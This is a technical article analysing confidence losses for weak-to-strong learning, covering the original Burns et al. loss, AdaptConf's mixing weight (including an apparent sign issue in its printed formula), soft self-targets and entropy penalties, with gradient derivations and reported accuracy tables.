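# Adaptive and uncertainty-weighted confidence losses for weak-to-strong learning

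## The original confidence loss and what an adaptive version can change

In weak-to-strong learning, a capable machine-learning model (the student) learns a task from labels produced by a less capable one (the weak model). The student never sees the true labels, and the question is how far it can outperform the weak model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) set up this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check.

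Weak labels contain mistakes, and a student that learns to reproduce all of them is no more accurate than the labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues therefore tried the confidence loss, a training objective in which the student learns partly from its own predictions. Those predictions make up the same share of the training target in every example. Later adaptive and uncertainty-weighted losses start from this loss and its experimental setting. They set the share example by example, or scale whole examples up or down, according to some measure of how reliable the student or the label is.

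### The weak-to-strong experiment

The experiment needs three trained models. Researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels (that is, they continue its training on one particular task). This weak model then labels examples it did not train on. Next, they fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels to measure the strong ceiling, which is the score the student's architecture reaches without label errors.

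For their language experiments, Burns and colleagues converted 22 classification datasets into two-class tasks. They split each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and labeled an item 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They balanced the classes, so random guessing scores 50%. They trained the weak model on half of the training data and had it label the other half. They kept items that share a question in the same half so that the weak model would not label questions whose answers it had already seen.

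A weak label can be soft or hard. If the weak model gives a candidate answer a 20% chance of being correct, the soft label is that probability, q = 0.2, and the hard label is the more likely class, 0. Hardening discards the weak model's uncertainty, since 0.45 and 0.05 both become 0. The 2023 language experiments used soft labels.

The usual training objective for such a task is cross-entropy. If the student gives class 1 the probability p and the label gives it the probability y, then

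CE(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a fixed weak label y, the cross-entropy is smallest when the student's predicted probability p equals y. If the weak label is 0.2, a student with p = 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 1.86 (in natural logarithms), which falls to 0.50 when p drops to 0.2. Training a student on weak labels with this objective alone is plain fine-tuning, the baseline that every confidence loss has to beat.

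Burns and colleagues score the outcome by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

PGR is 0 for a student no better than its weak model and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling. It is negative if the student is worse than the weak model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a typical case. On SciQ, a dataset of science questions, the weak model (GPT-2) reached 64.70% accuracy, the student (Qwen-14B) reached 77.90% after plain fine-tuning, and the ceiling was 93.40%. The student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, a PGR of 46%.

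PGR depends heavily on the size of the gap. With GPT-2 as the weak model, one point of accuracy on SciQ changes PGR by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues also used a better weak model, Qwen-1.8B, which scored 83.80% on the same task. This narrows the gap to 9.6 points, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by over 10 points. When the weak model is already good, a large difference in PGR between two losses can therefore come from a few test questions.

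The setting has changed little since 2023. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, use the same three training runs and the same measure, with much newer models, to test whether AI agents can do alignment research. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 on the same dataset. Methods reused from earlier papers evidently leave a lot of room for improvement on some tasks.

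Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained student can outperform the weak labels it is trained on because it already has good internal representations of the task, so the labels only need to point it towards what it can already do. But plain fine-tuning rewards agreement with the weak model on every example, including those the weak model gets wrong. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. In practice, the training data are finite and training is short, and the student ends up somewhere between imitating the weak model and learning the true task. The confidence loss is meant to move it towards the true task.

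### The original confidence loss

Burns and colleagues add a second cross-entropy term in which the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1, serves as the label. Write h for this hardened prediction: h = 1 if p is above a threshold t, and h = 0 otherwise. The loss for one example is

L = (1 − α) · CE(q, p) + α · CE(h, p).

The mixing weight α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the loss is plain fine-tuning. As α grows, the student learns more from its own current prediction and less from the weak label, whether or not the two agree.

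Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch, the group of examples processed together in training, so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. With their batches of 32, 16 examples have h = 1 and 16 have h = 0. They use one half because the classes are balanced; for unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share from the weak model's predictions. Adjusting the threshold guards against a familiar failure of training a model on its own output. If the student leans towards class 1 on most examples, a fixed threshold would turn that bias into labels, and training on them would strengthen it. However, an example's self-target now depends on which other examples share its batch, and Burns and colleagues consider the procedure practical only when the number of classes is small.

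The mixing weight α also changes during training, rising linearly from zero over the first 20% of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. It starts low because, before fine-tuning, the student's output layer has not learned what the two classes mean for this task, and a large α would train the student toward its own early guesses. The version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) kept the formula, the threshold and both maxima unchanged.

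The two terms collapse into one. Cross-entropy is linear in the label y, so a weighted average of two cross-entropies with the same p is the cross-entropy to the weighted average of the two labels:

L = CE((1 − α) q + α h, p).

The student then fits a single target that lies partway between the weak label and its own hardened prediction. Burns and colleagues note that this resembles both bootstrapping for noisy labels, which also replaces a doubtful label with a blend of the label and the model's current prediction, and self-training, where a model learns from labels it has assigned itself.

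When the smallest weak model supervised the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR over the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The batch-balanced threshold had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and datasets.

There is also some evidence that the loss works as intended. Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and the weak model gave the same answer on test items, separating the items that the weak model got right from those it got wrong. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on the weak model's mistakes. They also measured overfitting to the weak labels by calculating how much higher PGR would be if training stopped when accuracy on the true labels peaked rather than when agreement with the weak labels peaked. For large gaps between the models, the difference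 was about 15 points under plain fine-tuning and about 5 under the confidence loss, so the student overfitted less to the weak labels with the confidence loss.

Later results may not be directly comparable, because two versions of the loss are in circulation. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the code released alongside the paper, comes with a warning that its settings are not exactly the paper's. It sets the threshold from the average weak label in the batch, which is the general form of the half-and-half rule. Its default maximum for α is 0.5. Its warm-up also differs, with α rising from 0 to 0.05 over the first 10% of the steps and then jumping to 0.5. (This looks more like a mistake than a choice. The code multiplies by the fraction of all training completed, and multiplying by the fraction of the warm-up completed would have given a smooth ramp.) Lang and colleagues built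 their experiments on this code with its default settings, and they describe α as fixed and usually 0.5. A baseline called the original confidence loss may therefore lack both the ramp and the α of 0.75 that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, for which the loss worked best.

### One form for all the variants

Most of the later losses fit a slightly more general formula:

loss = w · CE(target, p), with target = (1 − a) · q + a · s.

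Here w is the example weight, a is the mixing weight, and s is the self-target, the part of the target that comes from the student. Plain fine-tuning has w = 1 and a = 0. The original confidence loss has w = 1, a = α and s = h.

To compare variants it helps to know in which direction each of them moves the student, and by how much. Let z be the student's logit, the unbounded score that the logistic function turns into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Treat the target y as a constant, as OpenAI's code does when it blocks gradients from passing through the hardened prediction. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

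dL/dz = w · (p − y).

Gradient descent moves the logit against the gradient, so the force on it is w · (y − p). Call this the pull. A positive pull raises the student's probability for class 1 and a negative one lowers it, and the pull vanishes when p has reached the target. Writing out the target splits the pull into a part due to the weak label and a part due to the student itself:

pull = w · [(1 − a)(q − p) + a(s − p)].

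A new loss can change four things in this scheme. One is the example weight w, which scales the example's gradient without changing its direction or the point where it reaches zero. A small w therefore slows the student's approach to a bad label, but training still pushes the student toward that label unless w = 0, which is equivalent to removing the example. In a real training run, a low weight is still useful because examples affect the same parameters, and those with higher weights have more influence.

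The mixing weight a determines where the student should settle between the weak label and the self-target. Changing a can make the loss push the student away from the weak label instead of towards it.

An adaptive version can also change the self-target s. The original loss sets s to 0 or 1, which overstates the student's certainty. An adaptive loss could use the student's probability unchanged, sharpen it slightly, or take the target from another source, such as an earlier state of the model.

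Finally, an adaptive version can change the direction of the cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy weights the logarithms of the student's probabilities by the label's probabilities, while reverse cross-entropy weights the logarithms of the weak label's probabilities by the student's. The gradient of the reverse form is no longer the difference between p and a target, so it must be derived separately.

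### When the student keeps a disagreement

Suppose that the student favours class 1 and the weak label favours class 0, so p is above 0.5 and q is below it. Take t = 0.5. The hardened self-target is 1, and the combined target is (1 − a)q + a. If this number lies above 0.5, the student can move all the way to its target and still favour class 1. Solving for a gives the condition for keeping the disagreement:

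a > (0.5 − q) / (1 − q).

For a weak label q of 0.2, the mixing weight has to exceed 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. This threshold is only 0.17 for a hesitant weak label of 0.4, and 0.47 for a confident one of 0.05. It rises as q falls, reaching 0.5 for a hard label of 0.

Below the critical value, the target drops abruptly during training. Suppose q = 0.2 and a = 0.3. The target is 0.44, so p falls towards 0.44 and crosses 0.5 on the way. The hardened prediction then flips from 1 to 0, and the target drops from 0.44 to 0.14. The term that had raised the target above the weak label now lowers it below, so the student ends closer to class 0 than the weak label is.

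Once α reaches its maximum of 0.5, the original loss lets the student keep every remaining disagreement with a soft label, however confident that label is. This is a drastic policy, and 0.5 is just large enough to produce it because q is never exactly zero. With hard labels, α = 0.5 puts the target exactly on the 0.5 boundary, so the same setting has a different effect if the weak labels are hardened first.

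Because p does not appear in the condition, whether a disagreement lasts depends on the mixing weight and the weak label, not on the student's confidence.

### A sure student and an unsure one

Two examples illustrate how all the loss variants differ. Both use a weak label of q = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. In example A, the student is sure of the class opposite the weak label, with p = 0.9. In example B, the student leans toward that same class but is unsure, with p = 0.6.

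| | A: sure student | B: unsure student |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability p | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weak label q | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pull under plain fine-tuning | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Target of the original loss, α = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pull of the original loss, α = 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Target of the original loss, α = 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pull of the original loss, α = 0.75 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

These figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from experiments. They treat one example in isolation, with a logit that is free to move. But a real student's predictions all depend on the same parameters, and the pulls of thousands of examples add up in them. The simplification matters most for plain fine-tuning, where a free logit would always end at the weak label and no student could surpass its weak model. Real students do surpass it, and Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree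 with the weak model's mistakes less often than smaller ones do, even with the same objective. The pull measures how strongly the loss pushes one prediction, but how far that prediction moves depends on everything else the student is fitting.

The table does show, however, that plain fine-tuning pulls the student hardest when it confidently disagrees with the weak label, because its prediction is then furthest from the label. If the student's confidence is informative, this is backwards, since those are the disagreements in which the weak model is most likely to be wrong.

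With α = 0.5, the original loss reduces the pull toward the weak label by 0.4 for both students and gives both the same target of 0.6. If nothing else affected them, the sure student would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the unsure one would stay at 0.6, and the difference in their confidence would disappear. This happens because the self-target adds an upward pull of α(1 − p), which is 0.05 for the sure student and 0.2 for the unsure one. Rounding p up to 1 therefore gives more support to the less confident prediction. At α = 0.75, the setting for the largest students, the loss pushes the unsure student away from the weak label, from 0.6 up to 0.8.

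A single fixed α therefore gives the student's view the same share of the target whether the student is confident or nearly undecided, and whether the weak label is well founded or a guess. In a two-class task, exactly one side of a disagreement is right, so keeping the disagreement helps if the student is right more than half the time on examples of that kind and does harm otherwise. Because the same α applies to both kinds of example, raising it to protect the student's view on A also protects its view on B.

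The student's confidence does affect the original loss indirectly, through settings that depend on p, such as the threshold. If the student leans towards class 1 across a batch, the balanced threshold might be 0.65. The unsure student at 0.6 now falls below it, so its self-target is 0, its target is 0.1 and its pull is −0.5, which is stronger than under plain fine-tuning. The sure student is unaffected. But this effect depends on how an example ranks within its batch, so the same prediction of 0.6 could fall above the threshold in the next batch.

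The warm-up has a similar side effect. With a maximum of 0.5, α does not pass the critical 0.375 until 15% of the way through training, and until then the combined target favors the weak label in both examples. To cross over to class 0, the sure student's logit has to fall by 2.20 and the unsure student's by only 0.41. The unsure student is therefore much more likely to have switched to class 0 before the self-target is strong enough to prevent it, and after the switch the self-target reinforces the weak label. So the warm-up separates sure students from unsure ones to some extent, but how strictly depends on the learning rate and the length of training, which nobody sets for this purpose.

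An adaptive loss would do the sorting by design. If the student's share is 0.8 in example A and 0.2 in example B, the sure student's target becomes 0.84 and its pull shrinks to −0.06, so it stays almost where it was. The unsure student's target becomes 0.36 with a pull of −0.24, which moves it below 0.5, to the weak label's side. AdaptConf, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024 for vision models, is an adaptive loss that computes the mixing weight separately for each example. Other work leaves the mixture unchanged and focuses on the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues for relying on weak labels selectively and warns that confident but wrong labels can destabilize the student's training when the data differ from what the weak model was trained on.

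A reliable measure for setting the weight is hard to find. The case so far for A over B assumes that a student is right more often at 0.9 confidence than at 0.6. There is some support for reading the weak model's probabilities this way, because Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were mostly well calibrated, with labels given at 80% confidence correct about 80% of the time. The student's confidence is harder to interpret because the loss itself changes it. A hardened self-target pushes p towards 0 or 1 on every example, whether the student is right or wrong. If p also sets the mixing weight, then as a student becomes more confident in a mistake, the loss puts more weight on the student's own target, which makes the student more confident still.

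## Weighing the student against the weak model on each example

In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed AdaptConf for image classifiers and reported small but consistent gains over the original confidence loss. AdaptConf is meant to give the student's prediction more weight when the student is more confident. But when the student and the weak model disagree, the formula printed in the paper gives the student's prediction less weight as its confidence rises.

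### The loss and the idea behind it

AdaptConf keeps both terms of the original loss. For one example,

L = (1 − β) · CE(q, p) + β · CE(h, p).

With more than two classes, q and p stand for whole lists of probabilities, and h is the hard label for the student's most probable class. Guo and colleagues use neither a batch-balanced threshold nor a ramp for the weight. Write h_w for the hard label of the weak model's most probable class. The mixing weight is then

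β = exp(CE(h, p)) / [exp(CE(h, p)) + exp(CE(h_w, p))].

Because both labels may be wrong and nobody can check which one is, Guo and colleagues propose using confidence as a guide. They measure it by the distance between a model's soft prediction and its hard one, which gives the top class a probability of 1. If a student gives its top class a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy between the two predictions is only 0.11. At 0.6, it is 0.51. A small discrepancy indicates a confident student, and the loss should then rely more on the student's own prediction. Lang and colleagues, who use AdaptConf as a baseline, also describe it as a loss that adjusts to this discrepancy.

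### What the printed formula does

The formula for β simplifies a good deal, although Guo and colleagues do not carry out the simplification. The cross-entropy to a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to that class, so its exponential is one divided by that probability. Let p_max be the student's probability for its own top class and p_w its probability for the weak model's top class. Then

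β = (1/p_max) / (1/p_max + 1/p_w) = p_w / (p_w + p_max).

If the student and the weak model choose the same class, p_w equals p_max and β is 1/2, whether the student gives that class a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. If they choose different classes, p_w is smaller than p_max and β is below 1/2. β falls further as the student disagrees more confidently, because p_max rises and p_w falls.

When the two models agree, AdaptConf is therefore the same as the original loss with α = 0.5. When they disagree, it gives the student a smaller share than α = 0.5 would. The weak model's uncertainty does not affect β because only its top class enters the formula, so weak labels of 0.45 and 0.05 produce the same mixing weight.

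For student A from the earlier examples (p = 0.9, q = 0.2), the formula gives β = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. For student B (p = 0.6, q = 0.2), it gives 0.4. The table also shows the results with a minus sign in both exponents, which would make the formula match the explanation in the text.

| | A: sure student | B: unsure student |
|---|---|---|
| Pull under plain fine-tuning | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Pull of the original loss, α = 0.5 | −0.30 | 0 |
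| β as printed | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Target as printed | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Pull as printed | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| β with the sign reversed | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Target with the sign reversed | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pull with the sign reversed | +0.02 | +0.08 |

As printed, AdaptConf pulls the confident student toward the weak label almost as strongly as plain fine-tuning does, but barely moves the unsure student. An adaptive loss based on the stated idea should do the opposite.

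The paper may be missing a minus sign, or the experiments may have used the formula as printed. The paper does not specify which, or whether gradients pass through β during training. Checking the code that Guo and colleagues released should settle both questions, but this analysis uses only the printed equation.

Guo and colleagues calculated β for the CIFAR-100 validation images at four stages of training and found that a growing share of images had β = 0.5. They interpret this as the student coming to agree with the weak model's correct answers. The peak at 0.5 is consistent with both the printed formula and the same formula with the sign reversed, since both give 0.5 whenever the top classes match. The two versions differ only in whether the remaining images lie below 0.5 or above it.

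A later paper prints the same sign. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025), which cites Guo and colleagues, trains a student on quality judgments from weaker video models. Its second loss term is the entropy of the student's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, and training reduces it to make the student more decisive. The weight on this term is

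exp(entropy/T) / [exp(entropy/T) + exp(CE/T)],

where CE is the cross-entropy to the weak labels and T is a temperature that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over the first 10% of training. The weight itself also ramps up from zero over the same period. If the entropy is 0.3 and the cross-entropy is 0.6, the final temperature gives the student's term a weight of about 0.05. If both are 0.6, the weight is 0.5. So here too, a less certain student gets a larger weight on its own term. This makes a simple misprint in the first paper somewhat less likely, although the second group may just have copied the form.

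### Where a disagreement settles

The table shows only the pull at the start. Because β changes as the student's prediction moves, the endpoint needs its own calculation, which is not in the paper either. Take the two-class case in which the student favors class 1 and the weak label favors class 0. Then p_max = p and p_w = 1 − p, so β = 1 − p, and the target is

p · q + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − (1 − q)p.

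Treat β as a constant when taking the gradient. The pull is the target minus p, or

pull = 1 − (2 − q)p.

The pull is zero at p = 1/(2 − q), negative above this value and positive below it, so any student that starts on the class 1 side moves toward it. With q = 0.2, both A and B end at 0.556.

This number is always above one half for a soft weak label, so the student still disagrees with the weak model, but only barely. The student ends at 0.513 when the weak label is a confident 0.05, and at 0.625 when it is a less certain 0.4. With a hard label of 0, the student ends at exactly 0.5.

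The original loss with α = 0.5 also brings A and B together, but at 0.6 rather than AdaptConf's 0.556. This small difference matters in a real training run, where updates come in finite steps and other examples move the same parameters. At 0.556, the student's logit is only 0.22 above the point where it would switch to class 0, compared with 0.41 at 0.6, so it is easier to push an AdaptConf student to the weak label's side. The switch is hard to undo because once the student favors class 0, it agrees with the weak model, β becomes 1/2 and the target drops to 0.1.

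If gradients do pass through β, the margin shrinks further. Changing p then also changes the relative weight of the two loss terms, so training can lower the loss by shifting weight to the smaller term. On a disagreement, this adds a pull of −(1 − q)p(1 − p)z, where z is the student's logit. This pull is toward the weak label whenever p is above one half. For q = 0.2, it moves the endpoint from 0.556 to about 0.54.

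The printed sign does have one advantage. It reverses the feedback loop between confidence and mixing weight, so as the student becomes more confident in a disagreement, its share of the target shrinks. This stops the student from reinforcing its own mistakes, but also from reinforcing its correct disagreements.

### With the sign reversed

With minus signs in the exponents, the mixing weight becomes p_max/(p_max + p_w), which equals p on a two-class disagreement. The target is (1 − p)q + p, and the pull is

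pull = q(1 − p).

This is positive for every soft weak label and every p below 1, so the student drifts toward complete certainty in its own class. The push is stronger at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.9. A confident weak label makes q small, which slows the drift but never reverses it. With a hard label of 0, the push is zero, so the example has no effect on training.

An adaptive loss is supposed to protect the sure student and let the unsure one move to the weak label. Neither version does this with A and B, because of the range of β. The critical share for keeping a disagreement is 0.375 here and never above 0.5, while the reversed formula always gives the student more than half. To separate sure students from unsure ones, a formula would have to give the unsure ones less than the critical share, for example by comparing the student's confidence with a fixed standard instead of with its own probability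 for the other class.

### More than two classes

Guo and colleagues ran their classification tests with 10 to 8,142 classes. With many classes, β can be close to zero even when the student is unsure, because β depends only on the ratio of p_w to p_max, and the probability left for the weak model's choice is often tiny. A student that gives its own class 0.9 and the weak model's class 0.009 gets a β of about 0.01, and so does a far less certain student that gives them 0.3 and 0.003. On such examples, AdaptConf starts out close to plain fine-tuning.

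The student can still keep disagreeing with the weak model. Suppose the weak model gives its own top class 0.5, the student's top class 0.1 and the remaining 0.4 to other classes. Setting the student's probabilities equal to the target gives β = 0.40, with 0.46 for the student's class and 0.30 for the weak model's. The original loss with α = 0.5 would settle at 0.55 and 0.25. Soft labels that spread their probability over several classes thus make it easier for the student to keep disagreeing than a two-class label does.

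The number of classes also affects the start of training. An untrained classifier gives all classes similar probabilities, so p_w is close to p_max and β is close to 1/2 from the first step. Half of the target comes from a nearly arbitrary guess. Burns and colleagues avoided this with their warm-up. In AdaptConf as printed, β falls when the student starts to give its own guess a higher probability than the weak model's class, which provides some protection. With the sign reversed, β would rise instead, and an untrained student would reinforce its early guesses.

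### The temperature

Guo and colleagues allow one adjustment to the formula. As is common in distillation (training one network on another's outputs), they can divide the logits by a temperature T before computing the probabilities in the cross-entropy. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even and a T below 1 sharpens them. The effect on β is easiest to see if the ratio of probabilities is written as a difference of logits:

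β = 1 / (1 + exp((z_max − z_w)/T)).

Here z_max is the student's logit for its own top class, and z_w is its logit for the weak model's top class. At a very high temperature, β approaches 1/2 on every example, and AdaptConf becomes the original loss with α = 0.5. At a very low temperature, β approaches 0 on disagreements and stays at 1/2 on agreements.

For the sure student A, β is practically zero at T = 0.1, 0.10 at T = 1, 0.25 at T = 2 and 0.43 at T = 8. For the unsure student B, it ranges from 0.02 at T = 0.1 to 0.49 at T = 8. The temperature therefore controls how strongly the loss penalizes confident disagreement, but no temperature can raise the student's share above one half. As expected, Guo and colleagues report that a higher temperature increased the number of CIFAR-100 images with β near 0.5.

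### Results on weak labels alone

Guo and colleagues tested AdaptConf in many settings, but in most of them the student also gets true labels. Only seven comparisons use weak labels alone, as weak-to-strong learning requires. Five are on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. In these five, the weak models are compact networks such as MobileNet, and the students are larger networks trained for 240 epochs (passes through the data). The other two comparisons are on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and iNaturalist, with 8,142 species. Both use ViT-B as the student, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet images without labels.

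The table gives accuracy in percent. Standard distillation trains the student on the weak model's soft labels and is the closest equivalent to plain fine-tuning. The last column gives the student architecture's accuracy when trained on true labels with no weak model.

| Weak model and student | Weak model | Standard distillation | Original loss | AdaptConf | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
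| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.25 | 78.48 | 79.90 |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2, VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.51 | 72.93 | 75.26 |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 78.27 | 78.81 | 79.04 | 79.90 |
| ImageNet: ResNet50, ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
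| iNaturalist: ResNet101, ViT-B | 67.42 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 | 75.28 |

AdaptConf beat the original loss in all seven comparisons, by 0.19 to 0.42 points on CIFAR-100, 0.13 on ImageNet and 0.26 on iNaturalist. Guo and colleagues do not report PGR, but calculating it from their figures shows that AdaptConf raises it by 1 to 6 percentage points over the original loss. For the pair with the largest gap, MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50, PGR is 48% with standard distillation, 56% with the original loss and 58% with AdaptConf. Most of the improvement for this pair comes from adding a self-target, and making its weight adaptive adds little.

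These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. They amount to 19 to 42 images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and 65 out of 50,000 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 scores are averages over three training runs, but the paper mentions no repeated runs for ImageNet and iNaturalist, and its tables contain no standard deviations. For a single classifier with 78% accuracy, sampling 10,000 test images alone gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. The error is usually smaller for the difference between two students tested on the same images, because they tend to get the same ones right. The best evidence for a real effect is that the differences all have the same sign, although the five CIFAR-100 comparisons are not independent because they share a test set and some models.

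One would also expect these small differences from the printed formula. If Guo and colleagues ran it as printed and used an α near 0.5 for the original loss, the two methods would treat every agreement the same way and could differ only on disagreements, which become rarer as the student learns. The paper does not state which α produced the scores in its main tables, so this is a guess.

The CIFAR-100 experiments also differ from the 2023 language experiments in ways that limit what they can show. Guo and colleagues do not mention pretraining the CIFAR-100 students or setting aside half of the data to train the weak model. In ordinary distillation, the weak model labels the images it was trained on, so its labels are much more accurate than its test score suggests. If that happened here, trusting the weak label over a confident student would often be right, and the printed sign would be an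 advantage. The same policy could do harm where the weak labels are only as accurate as the weak model's predictions on new data.

These results date from early 2024. In later text-classification tests by Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2025), AdaptConf mostly matched or did worse than the original loss.

### Results with additional labels

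In the remaining experiments, the student learns from the dataset's labels as well as from the weak model. These runs are the basis for the abstract's claim that weak supervision can surpass training a strong model on the whole dataset. When trained on weak labels alone, no student in the table above scored as high as it did when trained on true labels.

With both kinds of labels, AdaptConf beat the original loss on all 11 CIFAR-100 pairs, by 0.14 to 0.63 points. On ImageNet, it led by 0.36 points with a ResNet34 student and by 0.30 with a ResNet50. With the pretrained ViT-B, it led by 0.16 points on ImageNet and 0.13 on iNaturalist.

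The CIFAR-100 pair of MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50 is the most informative of these. ResNet50 scored 80.43% when trained on true labels alone, and adding standard distillation from the much weaker MobileNet lowered this to 78.64%. Using the original loss instead of standard distillation raised the score to 80.75%, and using AdaptConf raised it to 80.98%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the student's own predictions in the loss, which can offset the influence of a poor weak model. But the original loss also includes those predictions, and it accounts for 2.11 of the 2.34 points between standard distillation and AdaptConf.

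The few-shot tests use miniImageNet, where a model must tell five classes apart after seeing one or five labeled images of each. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet36 student with a ResNet12 or ResNet18 as supervisor. In the first stage of training, ordinary classification, AdaptConf beat the original loss by 0.12 to 0.63 points. In the second stage, which trains the model directly on few-shot tasks, it led by 0.15 to 0.23 points but tied with standard distillation at 66.08% in one of the four comparisons. Another of the four is not really weak-to-strong learning, because the ResNet18 supervisor scored 66.51% and the best student 65.95%.

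For the noisy-label tests, Guo and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They replaced 20% of the labels at random in one and systematically changed 40% to a similar class, such as truck to automobile, in the other. AdaptConf had its largest leads over the original loss in these tests, at 1.09 and 1.03 points on the two versions of CIFAR-10. But on both versions it only matched training without a weak model, at 93.69% and 96.13%, while the original loss fell below that baseline. On CIFAR-100, AdaptConf beat the baseline by 0.81 points with systematic errors and by 0.44 with random ones. Part of its advantage over the original loss in these tests therefore comes from not falling below the baseline.

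### Does AdaptConf remove the need for tuning?

Guo and colleagues present AdaptConf as more robust because nobody has to choose α by hand. To test this, they varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 in the original loss and T from 0.1 to 8 in AdaptConf, for several pairs of networks. Accuracy fluctuated more with the original loss, and average accuracy over the settings tried was higher with AdaptConf.

The comparison favors AdaptConf, though. At α = 0.9, nine tenths of the target comes from the student's own hardened prediction and only one tenth from the weak labels. AdaptConf as printed cannot reach such a setting, because β stays between 0 and 1/2 at every temperature. Some of its stability therefore comes from its narrower range, and limiting α to at most 0.5 might have given the original loss much of the same stability. The average over all settings also includes poor values of α that a short trial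 would rule out. To choose between the two losses, it is more useful to compare the score at the best α with the score at the best T under the same tuning budget.

AdaptConf also has its own settings. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 10 for distillation in the few-shot experiments. They also list a "threshold" of 8 for the classification stage, 0.25 for the few-shot stage and 0.5 for the noisy-label tests, but the printed loss contains no threshold and they do not explain what it does. The threshold differs by a factor of 32 between two stages of the same experiment, which suggests some tuning. The sweep does support the narrower claim that a badly chosen temperature reduces accuracy less than a badly chosen α.

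## Soft self-targets and product targets

The original loss and AdaptConf both round the student's prediction to a hard class before using it as a target. In the original loss, this rounding favors the less confident student B (p = 0.6) over the more confident student A (p = 0.9). An alternative is to leave the prediction as a probability. The effect depends on whether gradients pass through the self-target.

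### A soft self-target held constant

In the general formula, a soft self-target means s = p, so the student trains on the target (1 − a)q + ap. If the code treats this target as a constant, the gradient is

dL/dz = p − (1 − a)q − ap = (1 − a)(p − q).

This is the gradient of plain fine-tuning multiplied by 1 − a. The self-target drops out because it always equals the prediction it is meant to support. With a = 0.5 and a weak label of 0.2, the pull is −0.35 for A and −0.20 for B, half of what plain fine-tuning gives. A logit that can move freely would still end at the weak label.

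With ordinary gradient descent, the soft mixture is therefore plain fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. Adam removes most of even this difference, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which cancels any constant factor shared by all gradients. Burns and colleagues' released code uses Adam for every student except the largest. Adding a soft mixture to that code, with the target held constant, would produce nearly the same student as plain fine-tuning.

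If a differs between examples, the factor no longer cancels, and 1 − a acts as an example weight.

Sampling gives a similar result. If the student draws its own label at random, picking class 1 with probability p, the average label is p, so the self-target doesn't shift the student's prediction on average. This holds only if the student samples from its full distribution and learns from each label before its prediction has changed much. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a study of language models trained repeatedly on their own answers, supports both conditions experimentally. It found that the easiest way to protect against overconfidence was to fit each self-generated answer only once and to sample it without cutting off the less likely options. A hardened self-target, by contrast, always takes the most likely class.

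### When gradients pass through: the entropy penalty

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested a loss with the same soft mixture but described it differently:

L = (1 − a) · CE(q, p) + a · H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is the entropy of the student's prediction. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at full certainty, so minimizing it makes the student's predictions more confident. This loss has the same value as the soft mixture, because the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is its entropy, but its gradient is different. The second term acts as a penalty only if gradients pass through the target as well as the prediction.

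The derivative of H with respect to p is −z, the negative of the student's logit. Multiplying by p(1 − p), as in the earlier derivation, gives the pull:

(1 − a)(q − p) + a · p(1 − p)z.

The second part pushes the student toward whichever class it already favors. This push is zero at p = 0.5, where the logit is zero, peaks at p = 0.82, and fades near certainty. With a = 0.5, it adds 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, which brings their pulls to about −0.25 and −0.15.

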